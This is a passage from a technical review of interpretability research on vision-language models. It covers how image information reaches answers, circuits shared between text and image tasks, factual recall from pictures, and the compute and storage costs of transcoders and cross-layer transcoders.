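Patching indicated that Qwen used the direct path for recognition, but recognition didn't depend on it. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the model reroutes image content through the text when the direct path is blocked, and that this fallback can mislead researchers who rely on knockouts.

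Their warning applies to Zhang and colleagues' finding that blocking the last token from the image had almost no effect. The last token may still use the image normally, especially since the nine-layer window left the other 31 layers open. Zhang and colleagues also found large drops when the question tokens couldn't read the image. This is stronger evidence that the blocked path matters, because a fallback can only make a path look less important than it is. The same reasoning supports Neo and colleagues' finding that blocking the last token's access to the image hurts recognition.

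But the last token may always read from both the image and question tokens, with no rerouting. Suppose that for a picture of a star, the image tokens add 10 to the score of "star" and the question tokens add 4. If the image tokens now represent a circle while the question tokens still represent a star, "circle" gets 10 and "star" gets 4. After the softmax, "star" has a probability of about 0.25%, so the patch seems to have no effect. If noise replaces the picture, "star" has 4 against 0, or a probability of about 98%, even though the question tokens contribute exactly as much as before.

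The paired test therefore shows which source determines the answer when the two disagree, but it can miss a contribution from the other source. Measuring the change in scores before the softmax would detect that contribution. In the example, the lead of "star" over "circle" would drop from 14 to −6 if only the image tokens changed, and to −14 if both groups changed.

Image content may also reach the answer by a third path, through the special tokens that chat models insert around the question, for example to mark the start of the assistant's turn. Salazar and colleagues neither patched nor blocked these tokens, and they note that image content could pass through them when the last token is blocked from attending to the question tokens. This path could also explain why Qwen recognized shapes equally well whichever of the other paths was blocked. Blocking the special tokens too would test this.

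LLaVA-1.5-7B is the hardest case to reconcile with Salazar and colleagues' account. Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered its accuracy on synthetic recognition from 100% to 24.5%, the same as its accuracy without an image. Yet they report that patching on recognition shows the same general pattern in LLaVA as in Qwen, where the question tokens play no part.

Patching may have missed information that both pictures in a pair share. The circle and the star have the same colour and position, so the question tokens can carry the position without the patch changing it. If the last token uses the position to find the right image tokens, the question tokens are essential even though they don't carry the shape. Researchers could test this by moving the shape as well as changing it. Without that test, the explanation that both earlier studies were right about their own tasks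 is weakest for LLaVA-1.5, the model on which their findings conflict.

### Descriptions and reasoning in several steps

A one-word answer gives the model only one chance to use the image. *FG-TRACER* (Saporita, Pipoli and colleagues, 2026) extends knockouts to captions and written reasoning, where their effect is harder to measure. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small changes compound. If a knockout lowers each token's probability by 5%, the probability of a 125-token answer falls by 99.8%.

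Saporita and colleagues correct for this by taking the L-th root, where L is the number of tokens:

Δ = 100 · (p̂^(1/L) − p^(1/L)) / p^(1/L)

Here p is the answer's probability in the normal run, and p̂ is its probability with attention blocked. In the example, Δ is −5% regardless of the answer's length.

The experiments covered LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaMA 3.2-11B-Vision, which reads the image through separate cross-attention layers. When the models wrote captions or read text in a picture, the last token still took information directly from the image after most of the image content had reached the text tokens. Blocking this direct path lowered the answer's probability, so the path through the text tokens didn't fully replace it.

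This seems to conflict with *Line of Sight*, in which removing the image tokens after layer 12 of LLaVA-NeXT hardly affected the descriptions. But that study scored only how coherent the descriptions were, while Saporita and colleagues measured the probability of specific words.

The timing also differed between models, so we can't infer from LLaVA when image content reaches the text in other VLMs. In LLaVA-1.5, it reached the text in two stages, starting in the earliest layers, as Zhang and colleagues had found. The transfer happened in a single stage in both LLaMA 3.2-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, at the first cross-attention layers in the former and in the middle layers in the latter.

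For questions about charts, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering. The image affected the reasoning, but once the reasoning was in the prompt, the final answer depended mostly on the text. A long reasoning chain can therefore become the main way image content reaches the answer.

Saporita and colleagues also measured which words became less probable when the text tokens could not attend to the image. In LLaVA's captions, the probability fell by 70% for "another" and 55% for "near", but by only 10% for "a". They conclude that words for relationships and context are visually grounded. Yet the probability of "food" fell by only 1%, because LLaVA usually writes it in set phrases such as "a plate of food". In LLaMA's answers about charts, the probability of "examine" fell by 77%, one of the largest drops.

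"Examine" doesn't describe anything in a chart. Its probability may fall so far because "look at" would have fit equally well, so a small disturbance can change the output. "Food" is almost certain after "a plate of", whatever the image shows. The measure therefore reflects both how much a word depends on the image and how predictable it is from the sentence.

### Removing the image tokens at one layer

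In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) set the image tokens to zero at one layer at a time, as in *Line of Sight*. They measured the accuracy of seven VLMs on six benchmarks, which included questions about photographs, text in pictures and documents.

Masking the image tokens in the early layers caused large drops in accuracy, especially at a few specific layers. Masking them after about layers 18 to 20 made little difference. These layers are at a relative depth of 0.56 to 0.63 in a 32-layer model and 0.64 to 0.71 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The Qwen range falls within the range where Che and colleagues found that a count moves out of the image tokens.

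The exception was that masking a single late layer, such as layer 29, lowered accuracy again in LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP and VIP-LLaVA. Song and colleagues call this a "review" layer and compare it to a person glancing back at a picture before answering. They found no sign of it in Qwen2-VL or Qwen2.5-VL.

The claim that layer 29 is a review layer is hard to reconcile with the claim that the model no longer needs the image after layer 20. Each layer builds on the output of the one before, so if the image tokens are set to zero at layer 22, later layers receive no image content either. If the model needed the image again at layer 29, masking at layer 22 should therefore have hurt performance at least as much as masking at layer 29.

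Song and colleagues' description suggests that the zeros carry forward, but they may have restored the image tokens after the masked layer. If so, the model could review the image at layer 29, but the stable accuracy after layer 20 would show only that it can do without the image at one of those layers at a time, not in all of them together.

If the zeros do carry forward, the late drop is more likely to be damage from the zeros themselves. Emptying sink tokens, for example, can change how text tokens attend to one another. Replacing the image tokens at layer 29 with those from another picture would avoid this problem. If the answer changed to fit the other picture, the model would be using the image tokens at that layer.

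Song and colleagues also calculated how much each layer's attention over the image differs from the last layer's. In LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, this difference rose again at layer 29. Attention therefore changes there, but that doesn't show that the answer depends on the image information read at that layer.

In another test, they decoded answers directly from the intermediate-layer states of Qwen2.5-VL. Accuracy was close to zero before layer 18 and then rose, so they take layer 18 as the point where image and text have merged. However, an intermediate state can contain the right information before the output matrix can decode it. Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in LLaVA-1.5-13B, where the answer first appeared in lowercase in the middle layers and was capitalized only later.

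### Measuring information without changing the model

Wu, Zhang and Zhou (2026), in *How Vision Becomes Language*, looked at the same process without an intervention. For each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, they averaged the image tokens into one vector and the question tokens into another. They then estimated how much information the two vectors contain about the model's prediction, using the same six types of GQA question as Zhang and colleagues. Their method, partial information decomposition, divides the total into four quantities:

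- Redundant information (R) is available from either vector. Both might reveal that the picture shows a dog.
- Vision-unique information (U_V) is available only from the image vector.
- Language-unique information (U_L) is available only from the question vector.
- Synergistic information (S) requires both. If only the image vector contained the colours of two cars and only the question vector contained which car the question is about, neither would be enough to predict the colour in the answer.

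The total is the sum of these four:

I(X_V, X_L; Y) = R + U_V + U_L + S

where X_V and X_L are the two vectors and Y is the prediction.

Wu and colleagues describe three stages. In layers 0 to 10, vision-unique information drops quickly while language-unique information rises slightly. In layers 10 to 20, vision-unique information falls more slowly and redundancy usually grows. From layer 20 on, language-unique information rises sharply. At the end, it averages 18.05 of 22.28 bits, or 81%. Its share ranges from 48% when the task is to choose between categories of object to 97% when the task is to say where something is.

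Information can count as "language-unique" even if it came from the image. Once attention has copied a car's colour from the image to the question tokens, the colour counts as language-unique if the averaged image vector no longer reveals it. Averaging also blurs differences between image tokens, so a detail can be missing from the average but still available to the last token from a single image token. Wu and colleagues interpret the three stages as the translation of visual evidence into language. This would fit the text-mediated path, but a statistical decomposition can't show that the model used that path.

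The paper also reports a total of 13.62 bits for a question type with yes-or-no answers, which can carry at most one bit. The total can be higher because the appendix defines Y as the score of the correct answer, a continuous quantity, so it doesn't measure information about the answer itself. The abstract puts synergy below 2% of the total, but the paper's final-layer averages give 1.28 of 22.28 bits, or about 6%.

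More seriously, the reported values seem inconsistent with the formula for redundancy. Wu and colleagues set the redundancy R to the smaller of the information in the image vector and the information in the question vector. They then subtract R from each to get the vision-unique information U_V and the language-unique information U_L, so one of these must be zero. But for questions about attributes, they report 2.01 bits for U_V and 14.18 bits for U_L. They may have combined several estimates without explaining how. They caution against taking the absolute values literally and put more weight on the trends.

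They also ran a knockout on LLaVA-1.6-7B, which had shown nearly the same trends. They blocked attention from the question tokens to the image at all 32 layers, and predicted that vision-unique information, synergy and the total would rise. All three rose for questions about spatial relations, and the total grew from 23.20 to 25.20 bits. But the total fell slightly for three of the six question types.

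The language-unique information is a better test of their interpretation. If much of it is image content that has moved into the question tokens, it should drop when those tokens can't attend to the image. Instead, it rose from 21.48 to 23.14 bits for spatial relations and changed by less than 4% in four of the other five types. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same knockout lowered accuracy on Salazar and colleagues' synthetic recognition test by 75.5 points. Wu and colleagues don't report accuracy under their knockout, so it is unclear whether the language-unique information stayed high because the model could still answer or because the measure doesn't track the image content needed to answer.

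## The same task posed in text and in an image

The knockouts and patches in the previous section traced how image content reaches the answer, but didn't compare that route with the one for the same facts given as text. Comparing them is a demanding test of the shared semantic space, because if a picture of three trees and the words "tree tree tree" activate the same features from early on, the model should be able to process both with the same components.

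*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) presents five tasks in both text and images. In the counting task, the model is given either a list such as "book tree book cup cup ball tree" or a picture of the objects, and has to output the number of trees. In the arithmetic task, the calculation is either typed as text or printed on a white image. The other three tasks are to name the colour of an object from its place in a row, recall a fact about a person or landmark, and judge whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral.

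The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent, with text first and images second.

| Model | Counting | Arithmetic | Colour ordering | Factual recall | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 79.3 / 70.9 | 99.2 / 67.6 | 86.8 / 74.2 | 73.5 / 68.1 | 97.4 / 92.6 |
| Pixtral-12B | 49.3 / 66.1 | 25.7 / 22.7 | 77.4 / 80.6 | 83.4 / 45.0 | 98.3 / 69.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.3 / 73.4 | 99.0 / 87.5 | 76.1 / 46.0 | 80.7 / 66.5 | 98.7 / 92.6 |

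Text usually wins, though Pixtral counts and orders colours better from pictures.

### Finding the two circuits

Here, a circuit is the set of components a model needs for a task. A component is an attention head or a single MLP neuron at one position. Nikankin and colleagues divide the positions into data (the list or the image), query (the question) and the last token.

To score a component u, they pair each prompt p with a counterfactual prompt p′ that has a different answer, such as a list with two trees and one with three. They then estimate how far the model's preference for the right answer would change if the component had its activation from p′:

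E(u) = |(a_u(p′) − a_u(p)) · ∂LD/∂a_u|

LD is the difference between the two answers' scores before the softmax. The gradient is an average over five points between the two prompts' input embeddings. This method, attribution patching, approximates the effect of a patch for all components at once.

Nikankin and colleagues then keep the highest-scoring components and replace the activations of all the others with those from p′. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that remains. The circuit is the smallest set of components with a faithfulness above 80%. On average, it contains about 5% of the components for text and 13% for images according to the paper's table, though the paper's text gives 7% and 15%. Images have more positions, and a component is counted separately at each one.

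They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, and correct it for chance:

overlap = (IoU − IoU_random) / (1 − IoU_random)

If each circuit has 100 of 1,000 components and the two share 40, their IoU is 40/160 = 0.25. Two random circuits of that size would share about 10, for an IoU of 0.05, so the corrected overlap is 0.21.

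The overlap averaged 18% across models and tasks. It was 38% at the last token, 12% at the query positions and almost zero at the data positions. A word in a list has no matching patch in an image, so the comparison at the data positions ignores position and covers only which heads and neurons are involved, yet almost none were shared.

The 18% may understate how much the circuits share. For factual recall in Qwen2-VL, the text circuit has 2% of the components and the image circuit has 8%, so the IoU would be only 0.25 even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one. There is also no estimate of how much two circuits for the same task and modality overlap. Splitting the text prompts in half and finding a circuit for each half would provide one.

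### Swapping parts of the circuits

Two sets of components can do the same job without having any members in common. To test whether this was true of the text and image circuits, Nikankin and colleagues replaced the query part of the text circuit with the query part of the image circuit and measured faithfulness on text prompts. They did the same in the other direction and for the other parts of the circuits. They scaled the results so that 0 means no better than random components and 1 means as good as the original circuit.

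Faithfulness stayed high after they swapped the query parts or the last-token parts. When they swapped the data parts, faithfulness fell to the level of random components on all five tasks. They conclude that the model processes the question and produces the answer in functionally equivalent ways for both modalities, but processes the data differently.

The swap exchanges lists of components, though, not activations. When the image circuit's query components replace those in the text circuit, they still process the text prompt. The result therefore shows that the components that matter for the question in one modality are sufficient in the other, although the two sets overlap little. It doesn't show that the model represents "three trees" with the same vector in text and in an image.

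Activation patching would test whether the model represents a number the same way for text and images. One could show the model an image of two trees and replace the last token's state at some layer with its state from a written list of five. If the answer changed to "five", the later layers would be using the same representation of the number in both cases.

Another possible explanation for the query result is that the query positions hardly affect the answer. Salazar and colleagues found that for some tasks, image content goes straight to the last token. In that case, random components would work almost as well at the query positions as the original ones, and the scaled score would divide one small difference by another. The unscaled scores would show whether this happened.

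The failure at the data positions is stronger evidence against a shared space that covers the whole computation, but not against one that begins later. Even Gemma 3, whose pre-training included images from the start, processes a list and a picture with different heads and neurons. For a list, attention might match repeated words, while for a picture it might group the patches that belong to each tree. Both could still end with the number three in the same direction of the residual stream. So a feature that is active for both modalities at the last token is no evidence that the model computed it in the same way.

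### The heads that produce a count

Che and colleagues examined the components that lead to the answer by patching one attention head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B between pictures with different numbers of dots. Only 43 of the 784 heads noticeably changed the answer's score.

The three most important heads are in layer 26 of 28. The first gives only 3% of its attention to the image. The other two give about 30%, but almost none of that goes to the dots. Che and colleagues decoded each head's output into words with a trained translator and the model's output matrix. For these three heads, the right number was among the top ten words in 83% to 92% of cases. Several important heads in layers 16 to 19 give most of their attention to the image, up to 94%, but their output rarely decodes to the right number.

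So some heads collect information from the picture, and others use information from earlier layers to produce a number. The heads in layer 26 are good candidates for an answer stage that pictures and lists share, since they attend little to the dots. Che and colleagues didn't test lists of words, but patching the same heads on Nikankin and colleagues' text prompts would show whether they contribute to counting in both modalities.

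They did compare visual tasks with one another. Among the 20 most important heads for each task, the IoU between counting and tasks that require reasoning was over a third, so they shared at least 10 heads. Colour recognition shared few heads with the other tasks. The late heads may therefore be used for several kinds of question, at least when the questions all involve pictures.

In InternVL3.5-8B and Qwen3-VL-8B, as in Qwen2.5-VL, the count moves from the image tokens to the last prompt token. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens also lose their influence, but the last prompt token doesn't gain it. Che and colleagues suspect that LLaVA's training left this circuit underdeveloped.

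Training the models on 8,000 simple pictures of dots and polygons raised Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy on PixMo-Count, a counting benchmark, from 58.8% to 64.2%, and its scores on three general visual benchmarks by 1.5 points on average. Training on recognizing colours and shapes didn't improve reasoning, so the gain seems specific to counting. But the training adjusted attention in every layer, so the result doesn't show that the counting heads were responsible.

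### Moving late image states into earlier layers

If the two modalities differ mainly in how the model processes the data, the cause of the accuracy gap should lie in the image tokens. Nikankin and colleagues compared each image token with the most similar token in the matching text at the same layer. The average cosine similarity rose with depth, but it became high only after the question tokens had taken in much of the image content. In Gemma, the similarity was high through most of the model.

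They suspected that the image tokens take on a text-like form too late to be useful, and tested this by back-patching. They ran the model on a picture, saved the image tokens' states at a late layer, and ran it again with those states at an earlier layer:

h_i(destination) ← h_i(source), for every image token i

From the earlier layer on, the question tokens can then attend to image states that have already passed through many more layers. The patch covers one, three or five neighbouring layers and changes no weights.

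Accuracy on pictures rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap to text. Pixtral improved by 17.8 points on sentiment, but Qwen2-VL improved by only 0.3 on factual recall. On 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard benchmark about photographs, the three models improved by 3.2 to 4.6 points.

These figures are probably too high, because Nikankin and colleagues tried hundreds of combinations of layers and reported the best one for each model and task. They don't mention choosing the layers on separate prompts. Qwen2-VL's gain of 2.1 points on sentiment is about five of 245 pictures, which could happen by chance when the best of several hundred attempts is reported. Chance is a less likely explanation for the VQAv2 results because the sample is larger, though the layers there may have been selected in the same way.

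Back-patching also gives the image tokens extra processing, which might help even if they don't become more like text. As a control, Nikankin and colleagues applied it to the text prompts. The gains were smaller than for images in about 79% of cases, but accuracy on text prompts was often already too high to improve much. Qwen2-VL could gain at most 0.8 points on arithmetic posed in text, compared with 32.4 points on arithmetic posed in an image. The control is fairer for tasks such as counting, where accuracy had room to improve in both formats.

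The layers that worked best give some support to their explanation. In Gemma, the three tasks with the largest gains improved most when the states were inserted at layer 3 or 5, where image tokens don't yet resemble the text much. Repeating the procedure lowered accuracy in all but one combination of model and task. They attribute this to the states becoming less and less like those the weights were trained on.

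It is still unclear why the patch works. For counting in Gemma, patching worked best from layer 36 into layer 5. Text tokens change a lot between those layers, so layer 5 doesn't normally receive states like those from layer 36, even for text. Early layers might benefit from image tokens that are closer to words, or the relevant objects might be easier to locate from the question tokens when the image states have passed through more layers. The LatentLens results suggest that image tokens already resemble text from the middle layers when they enter the model. If so, the patch may not be making them more like text.

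### Facts about a pictured landmark

Factual recall is a good test of whether the early layers matter, because earlier research on text models found that an important part of recall happens in those layers. When a model reads "Perito Moreno Glacier", early MLP blocks at the name's tokens add facts such as the glacier's location in Argentina. A model that sees only a photograph of the glacier must first recognize it. If recognition happens in the middle layers, the early MLP blocks have already run by then.

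Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues call this a two-hop problem in *Too Late to Recall* (2025). They asked 14 VLMs factual questions about the subjects of Wikipedia pictures, discarding any picture whose subject the VLM couldn't name, until each model had answered 1,000 questions. The text model that each VLM was built from answered the same questions with the subject's name in the prompt. Models without a separate text model, such as Gemma 3 and GPT-4o, answered the text version themselves.

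The table shows accuracy in per cent for eight of them. In the last two columns, the prompt included an instruction to reason before answering.

| VLM | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
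| Gemma 3 12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 36 | 31 | 42 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures, some only slightly. With 1,000 questions, a two-point difference like Qwen2.5-VL-7B's could easily be due to chance, but the LLaVA models' drops of 11 to 18 points are too large to be explained that way.

The gap between text and images is much smaller when unrecognized pictures are discarded. Gemma 3 12B has no gap here, but it has a 14-point gap in the factual recall task of Nikankin and colleagues. Pixtral's gap is 5 points here and 38 there. The questions differ, but much of the larger gaps may come from models failing to recognize the person or landmark.

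Venhoff and colleagues then looked for the layers that do the recall. They added noise to the name's tokens or to the image tokens and used attribution patching to estimate which attention and MLP blocks would restore the answer. The text models relied on the early layers at the name's tokens and the middle to late layers at the last token. The three LLaVA models they tested used only the second group. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both groups for pictures as well as for names.

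This analysis used only questions that the models answered correctly, so LLaVA can sometimes recall a fact without the early layers, although less reliably.

In another experiment, they trained linear probes to identify which of 50 ImageNet classes a picture showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly until the middle to late layers. In Gemma and Qwen, they did well at every layer. The probes read the average state of the question tokens, so they show when the object's identity reaches those tokens, not when the image tokens come to resemble words. A probe also learns its own directions at each layer, which may differ from those the model uses to represent a word such as "otter".

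In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the identity of an object arrives early, but the number of objects moves to the last prompt token only from layer 15 on, so the two apparently move at different depths.

To test whether LLaVA lacks the early MLP blocks' contribution, Venhoff and colleagues took, for each LLaVA model, 100 questions that it got wrong and its text model got right. They saved the text model's early MLP outputs at the name's tokens and inserted them into the LLaVA model. Its input has no name tokens, so they inserted the outputs at the position they estimated would push its answer furthest towards the text model's.

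This corrected 35% of the answers on average. Inserting the outputs at a random position corrected 16%, and back-patching corrected 13%. Back-patching also helped little with factual recall in the other study, and in Qwen and Gemma the text control worked better than back-patching in over half of the cases.

The experiment shows that LLaVA can use facts from those blocks when it receives them. But the comparison with random positions favors the main method, because only that method used the text model's answer to choose its position, and the reported result is for the best range of layers. The inserted outputs may also already contain "Argentina", so the result can't show that LLaVA lacks the fact because it recognizes the glacier late. A better test would insert a representation of the glacier's name, without facts about it, and let LLaVA's own MLP blocks recall the fact.

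LLaVA's gap may also exist because visual training changed the language model's weights and damaged some of its knowledge. The comparison used the original text model, so it can't distinguish this explanation from late recognition. Asking LLaVA the same questions with the name in text would help distinguish them.

The results with reasoning fit the two-hop account well. Once a model has written "Perito Moreno Glacier", the name passes through the early layers as ordinary text. With reasoning, Pixtral-12B gained 12 points on pictures but only 4 on names, and LLaVA-1.5-13B gained 9 on pictures and 1 on names. LLaVA-1.5-7B lost a point on pictures, which Venhoff and colleagues attribute to less structured answers. The extra computation that reasoning provides wouldn't by itself explain why the gains are usually larger on pictures.

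### Does training on images change how a model reads text?

If a VLM represents a drawing and a written description of it in the same way, training on images should also help it understand text that describes shapes. *A Failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) tests this with short Python programs that draw rectangles and trapeziums. The model has to count the shapes of each kind, either from the drawing or from the code.

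The code lists the coordinates of every line in random order, so the edges of one shape can be far apart in the code. Telling a rectangle from a trapezium also requires estimating the angles. The drawing makes the edges of each shape and their angles obvious. An answer is correct only if both counts are right.

Singh and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Mistral NeMo with the VLMs built on them, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. Both VLMs did much better with the drawing than with the code. With the code, they did no better than the text models, whether or not the prompt included examples or allowed reasoning. (LLaVA failed even with the drawing, at 6%, so they left it out of the rest of the study.)

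They also looked for visual structure in the models' states. In one test, they trained linear probes to predict the number of rectangles or trapeziums from the average state of the code's tokens. In another, they trained linear maps to match the code to its drawing among 256 candidates, using image vectors from DINOv2. The probes and maps both performed better than with a randomly initialized model, but about equally well for VLMs and text models. The pattern was the same when they used SigLIP as the image encoder or replaced the shapes with captioned COCO photographs.

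This limits what we can infer from a shared feature. A model can have a feature that is active on both the name and a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge, and still represent a trapezium quite differently in a drawing and in a list of coordinates. However, the task also tests whether the model can work out the geometry from shuffled coordinates, and it could fail at that step even if a suitable visual representation were available.

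Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to produce that representation from code. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, saw the drawing. A trainable copy, the student, saw only the code. The loss made the student's states at the last token match the teacher's at every layer:

L = (1/(N·d)) Σ_l ‖ĥ_student,l(code) − ĥ_teacher,l(drawing)‖²

Here N is the number of layers, d is the width of the residual stream, and the hats mean that each state has length 1. Neither copy received the counting question or the right answer during training. The student usually counted shapes in code better than both the original VLM and the text model, but the gains were modest when the prompt included examples. Its training drawings had at most four shapes each, but it also improved on drawings with up to eight. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 72.5% to 70.1%.

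The teacher's state at the last token probably contains information about the shapes even without a question, so the student may have learned to compute a useful summary of the code rather than an image-like state. Training another student to match the teacher's states for a written description of the shapes would help distinguish these possibilities. Because training could change all of the student's layers, its improvement also doesn't show that the original answer circuit can use an image-like state derived from text.

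## What limits these methods on large models

Yang et al. and Damianos et al. both traced their attribution graphs in Gemma 3 4B, a small model by current standards. Salazar et al. patched a model eight times that size, but patching only requires extra runs of the model. An attribution graph also requires a trained transcoder for every layer and labels for the features that appear in it.

### What one 4B model costs

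Yang and colleagues report their costs in enough detail to add them up.

| Step | Hardware and time | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training transcoders for 34 layers | 8 H100s, about 60 hours | 480 |
| Computing one graph | 1 H100, 20 minutes | 0.3 |
| Collecting activations for about 1,000 features | H100s, total time reported | 20 |
| Attention maps for 28,000 pictures | 1 H100, about 2 hours | 2 |

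Damianos and colleagues needed about 7 hours per layer on one A100, an older and slower chip, so all 34 layers took about 238 GPU-hours. Their dictionaries have a quarter as many features per layer. A set of transcoders for a 4B model therefore takes a few hundred GPU-hours, which many university groups can afford.

Training happens only once, but every new graph contains features that nobody has examined yet. If no features recurred between graphs, collecting activations for 24 graphs would take as much compute as training.

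Better software could probably reduce those 20 hours a lot. The example set contains about 28 million image and text tokens. A 4B model performs roughly 8 billion operations per token, so an H100 should process the whole set in well under an hour. Running the vision encoder over the same pictures for the attention maps took about two hours. By this rough estimate, most of the 20 hours goes into handling the features rather than running the model. CLT-Forge, a library for text models by Draye and colleagues, avoids repeated passes over the data. Each GPU holds part of the dictionary and keeps only the strongest examples of each feature as the text streams through, so a single pass covers every feature.

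The attention maps take up about 2 TB, or 71 MB per picture, because Yang and colleagues enlarged each map to the size of the picture before saving it. Each picture's underlying table has 256 by 256 numbers. Saving the tables at two bytes per number and enlarging them when needed would take about 4 GB for all 28,000 pictures.

### Layers, width and dictionary size

A per-layer transcoder has an encoder and a decoder, each with one weight for every combination of a feature and a residual-stream dimension. With L layers, width d and m features per layer, the total number of weights is

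2 · L · d · m

leaving out biases. Researchers usually make m a fixed multiple of d, so the total grows with the number of layers and with the square of the width.

The transcoders of Yang and colleagues have 2 · 34 · 2,560 · 163,840 = 28.5 billion weights, about seven times as many as the model they are used to explain. The smaller dictionaries of Damianos and colleagues have 7.1 billion.

Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, has 64 layers and is twice as wide as Gemma, with a width of 5,120. With the same ratio of features to width, its transcoders would have 215 billion weights. Training them on the same number of tokens would take about 3,600 H100-hours if training time grew in proportion to the number of weights. This figure is extrapolated from one training run and may well be too low, because a larger dictionary needs more examples to learn its rarer features.

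Whole collections of dictionaries are already large and take a lot of compute to train and label. Training the original Gemma Scope SAEs took about 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, according to Kravets and colleagues. They also estimate that relabelling the SAEs for Gemma-2-2B alone would take about half a million requests to a language model, roughly one per feature. Yang and colleagues' transcoders have 5.6 million features across all layers.

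### Image tokens

More image tokens increase the computation needed for everything that uses the dictionaries, though not the size of the dictionaries. In Gemma, up to 48 features are active at each position and layer, so a picture with 256 image positions can activate up to about 418,000 features across 34 layers, counting a feature again at each position where it is active. Yang and colleagues include at most the 7,500 most influential features in a graph before pruning it, less than 2% of that number.

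Saving activations for training also takes a lot of storage. A transcoder needs the input and output of each MLP block. For Gemma, at two bytes per number, these take up about 350 KB per token, or 89 MB per picture. Activations for the 216,000 pictures that Yang and colleagues trained on would take up about 19 TB.

Pictures also provide fewer useful examples per token than text. A few hundred tokens of text can provide a few hundred useful examples of what activates different features. Yang and colleagues point out that most pictures aren't complex enough for all 256 tokens to activate distinct features, and that in unfavourable cases a whole picture may be no more informative than a single text token. They give this as a main reason for not analysing all their features.

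### Dead features

The share of dead features is high in Gemma's early layers. Yang and colleagues tried dictionaries with 32, 64 and 128 features per residual-stream dimension and found that the share of dead features depended strongly on dictionary size. They suspect that the early layers either contain densely packed vectors from the vision encoder or need a much larger dictionary to separate the concepts.

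A larger dictionary seems unlikely to help when many of the existing features are unused. They may be unused because of how the dictionary is trained. A feature that never ranks among the 48 that TopK keeps doesn't affect the reconstruction, so it gets no training signal. It can stay unused even if the layer contains a concept it could represent.

A common remedy is an auxiliary loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), a collection of SAEs for every layer of seven of Alibaba's Qwen models, used such a loss with a weight of 1/32. Almost all of its SAEs had a negligible number of dead features by the end of training. Yang and colleagues trained on reconstruction error alone.

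The auxiliary loss may work less well for Gemma's transcoders than for the Qwen SAEs, which reconstruct the residual stream rather than the output of an MLP block, and most of which have 16 features per dimension rather than 64. But adding the loss would take less compute than enlarging the dictionary, so it would be a better first test. If the early layers then produced clear features for colours and textures, there would be more reason to believe that joint features appear only around layer 20.

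### Duplicate features, and what it costs to remove them

Yang and colleagues often found many nearly identical visual features in the same graph. Each layer's transcoder learns its dictionary independently, so if six successive MLP blocks all respond to fur, the graph can contain six fur features.

Duplicate features make a graph harder to read and can distort it. Suppose fur accounts for 0.6 of the influence on the word "otter", spread evenly over six features. Each has an influence of 0.1, so pruning may remove all six while keeping a less important feature with an influence of 0.15. An intervention can also fail because suppressing one copy leaves the other five active.

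Image tokens may be especially prone to this. Krojer and colleagues found that image tokens often change little through the middle layers, so successive MLP blocks receive similar inputs. Nobody has shown that this similarity causes the duplicates in Gemma, but comparing the number of duplicates at image and text positions would be an easy check.

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) addresses the problem by allowing a feature to write to several layers. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer, as before, but has a separate decoder vector for that layer and every later one. The predicted output of the MLP block at layer l′ is

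m̂_l′ = Σ_{l ≤ l′} W_dec^{l→l′} z_l + b_l′

where z_l contains the activations of the features that read from layer l. One fur feature can now account for the contributions of all six blocks, so the graph needs only one node for it at each position.

A CLT doesn't merge positions, however. If the otter covers 40 image tokens, the fur feature can still appear 40 times.

The extra decoders add many weights, because a CLT for a model with L layers has L(L + 1)/2 decoders rather than L. The table shows the resulting number of weights, calculated from the published sizes. The last two CLTs are hypothetical.

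| Model | Features per layer | Per-layer transcoders | CLT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) | 65,536 | 4.3 billion | 20 billion |
| Gemma 3 4B (34 layers) | 163,840 | 28.5 billion | 264 billion |
| Qwen3.5-27B (64 layers) | 327,680 | 215 billion | 3.6 trillion |

Draye and colleagues trained the CLT for Llama-3.2-1B on 300 million tokens of text. Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. They report saved activations of about 20 TB before compression and 4 TB after. That is a factor of five, but the best compression ratio they report is 3.6. Reducing the precision also introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5% in the activations.

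Two techniques made the training feasible. The features were divided among the GPUs, so no single GPU had to hold the whole CLT. The decoder also skipped inactive features once fewer than about 100 were active, which happened a third of the way through training. For a dictionary with 32 features per dimension, as in this CLT, skipping saves time only below that number.

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues at Google used similar techniques in *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). They report that skipping inactive features makes computation grow roughly linearly with the number of layers instead of quadratically. The number of weights still grows quadratically. They trained CLTs for only the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, neither of which accepts images.

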